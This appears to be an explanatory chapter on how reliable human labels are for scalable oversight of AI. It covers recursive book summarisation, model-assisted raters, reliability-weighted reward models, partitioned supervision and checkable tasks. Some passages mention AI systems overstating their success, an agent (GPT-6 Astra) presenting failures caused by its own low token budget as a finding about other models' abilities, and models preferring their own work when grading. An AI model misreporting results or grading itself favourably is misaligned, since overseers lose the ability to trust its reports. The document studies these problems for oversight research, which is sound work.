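The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain. With only 29 slight preferences, the true rate for them could be from about 41% to 76%. The test also counted a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as inconsistent, which makes slight preferences look less stable than they would if people had to pick one of the two outputs again.

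The researchers used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This makes the test cleaner, but slight preferences may still be worth training on. If somebody chooses A with the same probability each time and never declares a tie, a repeat rate of 58.6% means they choose their favourite about 71% of the time. Such votes are noisy, but they are right more often than not. This would explain why Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did better with low-confidence labels than without them.

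All the data on repeated votes here concern taste or opinions about harm. A rater who overlooks the claim about the ruined books may well overlook it every time.

For faithfulness, it would be better to ask raters to point out any unsupported claim before they choose an answer. In the example, only 30% of raters notice the unsupported claim, so a majority vote could still miss it. But if raters notice it independently, at least one of five will do so 83% of the time. A reviewer can then check that claim against the source. If the objection is correct, the developer can label the answer unfaithful even if the other four raters preferred it.

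## Labels for outputs that no single person can check

Anyone can settle a disagreement about the ruined books by rereading the three sentences about a library. Checking a claim about a novel could take all day, and a reviewer without medical training might never be able to settle a claim about surgery. Developers most need oversight labels for outputs that are this hard to check, because they can't judge for themselves whether the model did well.

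Raters who can't check an output directly have to judge it using a substitute, such as a shorter version of the source or a model's explanation of its answer. A mistake in the substitute can mislead every rater who uses it. These raters may then agree with each other more often than people who check a news summary against the article, but also be wrong more often.

### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, report that a rater took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. They therefore split the job into a tree of smaller ones:

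1. A program cuts the book into passages of around 600 tokens, about 200 passages per book.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The model does the same with up to eight of the new summaries at a time, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes two more rounds.

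Raters labeled single summaries from anywhere in the tree, mostly by choosing the better of two. At the bottom, they compared the summaries with the book's text. Higher up, they saw only the joined summaries from the level below, which a model had usually written, and were told to judge against those rather than the book. Three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

Raters can check a summary against its direct input, but a summary can be faithful to that input and unfaithful to the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". At the next level up, a rater who followed the instructions would have to accept a summary that mentioned a marriage proposal.

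Errors can therefore build up even if every label is correct. A detail in the final summary has usually passed through four summaries. If each one garbles 5% of the details it passes on, and no later summary corrects them, only 81% of the details in the final summary will match the book (0.95⁴). A perfect rater who checks the final summary against its direct input will reject 5% of the details and accept another 14% that are wrong, and a second perfect rater would make the same judgments.

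To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had two raters read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model hadn't seen in training. The two raters wrote their own summaries, then scored each other's and the models'. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, which is what we would expect if each independently picked the better one 89% of the time.

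That is higher than the 72% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' hired raters on summaries of Reddit posts. The difference doesn't show that books are easier to judge, because the book summaries came from models of two sizes with three kinds of training, so many of the differences in quality were probably obvious. The figure also measures agreement on overall quality, not faithfulness.

The readers gave the book summaries much lower scores than raters had given to summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated errors. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the model's average score was well below that of the human summaries.

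One summary of the novel *In an Instant* scored 2. It says Mo dies in a crash but later has her at a wedding, finding her mother a dance partner. Anyone could spot that contradiction without having read the book. The summary also calls Oz Vance's brother, an error that only someone who had read the book or a better summary could catch. Oz is the brother of Finn, the girl who actually dies in the crash.

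### Label quality higher in the tree

Raters agreed less when they found the input summaries less coherent, according to an appendix that gives no figures. Input summaries got worse towards the top of the tree, so the labels there were probably noisier. Agreement at that level depends on both the output raters are judging and the text they check it against.

The training results are consistent with this but are only weak evidence for it. A model trained only on the first branch of the tree (the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues list noisy labels as a possible cause, along with settings they hadn't tuned and a bug they couldn't rule out.

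They would have preferred to let raters use the input summaries as an aid and check the book whenever something looked confusing or contradictory. But their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the change would have complicated both the software and the raters' task. Current models can process a whole novel at once, so a team starting today would have less reason to make raters rely on the summaries alone.

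The tree does make it easy to check an isolated fact in the final summary, because a rater can follow it down through the lower summaries to the original passage. A team could do this for a random sample of details and report how many the original text supports. This wouldn't reveal what the summary leaves out, though. Wu and colleagues give the example of a slow build-up of love or resentment, where each sign is too small to be included in a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

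### When a model helps the rater

A rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer can ask a model for help. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied whether such help lets people catch the model's mistakes. They first reanalysed data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), in which people who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone.

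Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed to this success. If so, we might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. On a test about stories they had no time to read in full, conversation length made no detectable difference. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

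That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer, the pair scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. But on the questions the person can't answer, which are the ones where oversight is wanted, the pair is only as accurate as the model.

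The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read its arguments for both options. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

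| Experiment | Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| Chat | People who chatted with it | 69% |
| Chat | People who also read its arguments for both options | 73% |
| Online research | GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Online research | People who saw its answer | 74% |
| Online research | People who also saw its research questions | 73% |

None of the groups beat the model. The people who only chatted with GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than it did, and the small difference between the two groups of researchers could easily be due to chance. The freelancers each did about 16 hours of research, but they would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer.

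They also reported how confident they were before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. On average, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

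Becoming more confident in a wrong answer after a search can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who searches and finds nothing wrong should then be 81% confident in the answer. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%, because it drops to zero for those the search exposes. In the experiment, the average rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to whatever seemed to fit the answer.

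Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. Without a group that researched the questions before seeing the answer, we can't tell how much of the problem came from seeing it and how much from amateurs trying to research surgery in 20 minutes. With only twelve wrong answers, a handful of misleading web pages could also have affected the result.

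The participants relied on GPT-4's research questions to direct their search for its mistakes, but the questions were a weak form of help. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

### More agreement, less accuracy

Help from a model can make labels look much more reliable while making them worse. In the hypothetical case below, raters answer two-option questions, and each option is correct half the time. Raters who work alone are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Raters with help all see an answer from the same model, which is also right 75% of the time, and each rater accepts it 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

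| | Working alone | With the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| A majority of five is right | 89.6% | 74.9% |

The kappa of 0.81 with help meets even the strict cut-offs, while the 0.25 without help falls below nearly all of them. But the majority label is 15 points less accurate with help, because five raters who follow one model make the same mistakes. The raters in the book project faced a similar risk whenever two of them judged a summary against the same model-written input.

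A team can test for this by showing the model's answer to only half of its raters and including questions with known answers. If the raters who see the model's answer agree more but aren't more accurate, the extra agreement comes from the model. The team should also calculate the score a rater would get by accepting every model answer. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges beat "open consultancy", where a frontier model simply argues for the answer it has chosen. They caution that their results come from lay people, two-option questions and very simple forms of help, and provide little evidence about stronger methods such as multi-turn debate.

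### Learning from raters who know only part of the answer

A developer can also accept that raters are unreliable and allow for it in training. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater really values. A simple version of the idea multiplies the gap in reward by a reliability $\beta$:

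$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

This is the ordinary model when $\beta$ is 1, but when $\beta$ is 0 the rater chooses at random, so the vote provides no information for training the reward model.

Suppose raters reject false claims in short answers, which they can check, but miss them in long technical ones and choose whichever answer has more detail. An ordinary reward model averages over both kinds of comparison and learns to penalize false claims only slightly. A model with a low $\beta$ for the technical answers learns mainly from the short ones. In the paper's experiment, the adjusted models assigned a higher value to factuality than models trained with existing methods.

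The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of $\beta$. To estimate it, a team has to know which raters can judge which outputs, and if it knew that exactly, it could send each output to the right person. A positive $\beta$ also never reverses a vote, so if 56% of raters prefer the answer with the ruined books, their votes still count in its favour, but with less weight.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) covers problems that cross several specialities, where no single expert knows the answer and each can only rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the heart isn't the cause.

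In this scheme, each question has $K$ possible answers, with one specialist responsible for each. A program picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is theirs. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label. Otherwise, that answer is ruled out, and the program records whether the model had chosen it.

The model's accuracy $A$ follows from the share of questions, $q$, on which it avoided the ruled-out option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of $K-1$ wrong options, any of which the program was equally likely to have asked about, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

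$$1-q=\frac{1-A}{K-1}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad A=1-(K-1)(1-q)$$

If there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full label. To estimate accuracy as precisely as one full label does, a team needs $1+(K-2)/A$ "no" answers, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about four. In one test, Yin and colleagues had a model assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. It was right only about 22% of the time, so matching one full label would take about 65 "no" answers. Combining both kinds of label works better than using either alone, but in that test, adding 15 "no" answers for every full label reduced the standard error only from 2.9 points to 2.6.

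The method also depends on specialists correctly ruling out options. Suppose 5% of the ruled-out options are correct. A model that never makes a mistake will then choose the ruled-out option 5% of the time, so its estimated accuracy will be 85% with four options and 25% with sixteen. Yin and colleagues' experiments couldn't expose this weakness, because they generated the "no" labels from known answers instead of collecting them from specialists. They note that researchers have developed versions of the method for noisy labels.

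The estimated accuracy also guided an automatic search for better ways to combine language models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. This shows that weak labels can be useful for training, although the comparison reports the better of two scoring rules for each benchmark.

The scheme is little help with an ordinary faithfulness check. With only two options, a rater who can rule out "supported" can already choose "unsupported". The scheme also estimates average accuracy and leaves most individual items without a reference label. It would suit a question such as which of eight departments caused a fault described in a long incident report, since engineers in each department can usually say whether the fault was theirs.

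### Work that a program can check

Some outputs, such as formal proofs, can be checked without a rater. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so everyone who runs it gets the same verdict, however long the proof is. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, but this faithfulness check covers a few lines instead of hundreds of pages.

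Measurement can do a similar job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain. Nobody had to judge how original or promising the agents' ideas sounded, which is useful because AI may overstate its success, as the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests.

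Most office work has no such check. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A round in October 2026 covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models each met 65% of the grading criteria, and that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

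An experiment run by GPT-6 Astra shows why such work is hard to grade. Astra tested other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result would look plausible to a grader who read only the write-up, and five such graders might well agree that it was sound. To find the mistake, someone would have to think to check the settings and logs of the runs, and have access to them.

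*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A leading benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that an employer would accept the work. A team might save time by replacing its human graders with models, but if those models rated their own output above better human work, the labels could be reversed.

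Using more capable models may not remove that risk. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it. However, when Garg had models judge stories in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), they favoured their own model family only slightly. A team that wants to use an automatic judge can measure the bias on its own task by mixing in human work that its graders have already scored.

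### What to record with each label

Anyone who later uses the labels needs to know how the raters reached them, especially if nobody can repeat the check. The examples below are for a summary of a long novel.

| What to record | Example | What a later user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | Rater 14 "supported", rater 22 "unsupported" | Combine the votes by a different rule |
| Each rater's expertise | Has read the author's earlier books but not this one | Check whether the better-informed raters dissent |
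| What each rater saw, and in what order | Model-written summaries of chapters 1–9, then a model's verdict | Separate agreement about the book from agreement with a model |
| Reasons | "Chapter 4 calls Oz her brother, not his" | Recheck the dispute without reading the whole book |
| Unclear cases | "Unclear: the narrator may be lying" | Report a range instead of a single error rate |
| Whether the answer is known, and how | The team changed this fact in the source | Measure accuracy as well as agreement |

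Raters should give a verdict before they see any help and another afterwards, and the dataset should keep both. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did this and still became more confident in wrong answers, but comparing the two verdicts revealed the change. The researchers knew the confidence was misplaced only because experts had verified the answers beforehand.

A team that alters the source text can know some of the correct labels in advance. Wu and colleagues had their model summarise a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters had new names. The model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the altered text called him something else. A rater who knows about the change can label that name unfaithful without reading the book. A team could also change a few facts, give raters summaries that report the original facts, and count how many of those summaries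 they accept.

Full reading can also uncover errors that nobody thought to plant. It takes a long time. Wu and colleagues had two readers for each of 40 books, and together those readers must have spent over 1,000 hours reading and writing. But a small sample is still useful. Suppose people who have read the books check 100 details that ordinary raters accepted, and find that 10 are wrong. If the errors aren't concentrated in a few books, the true error rate among accepted details is probably between 6% and 17%. The readers should finish each book before they see a model's summary of it, so that they don't read it looking for confirmation.
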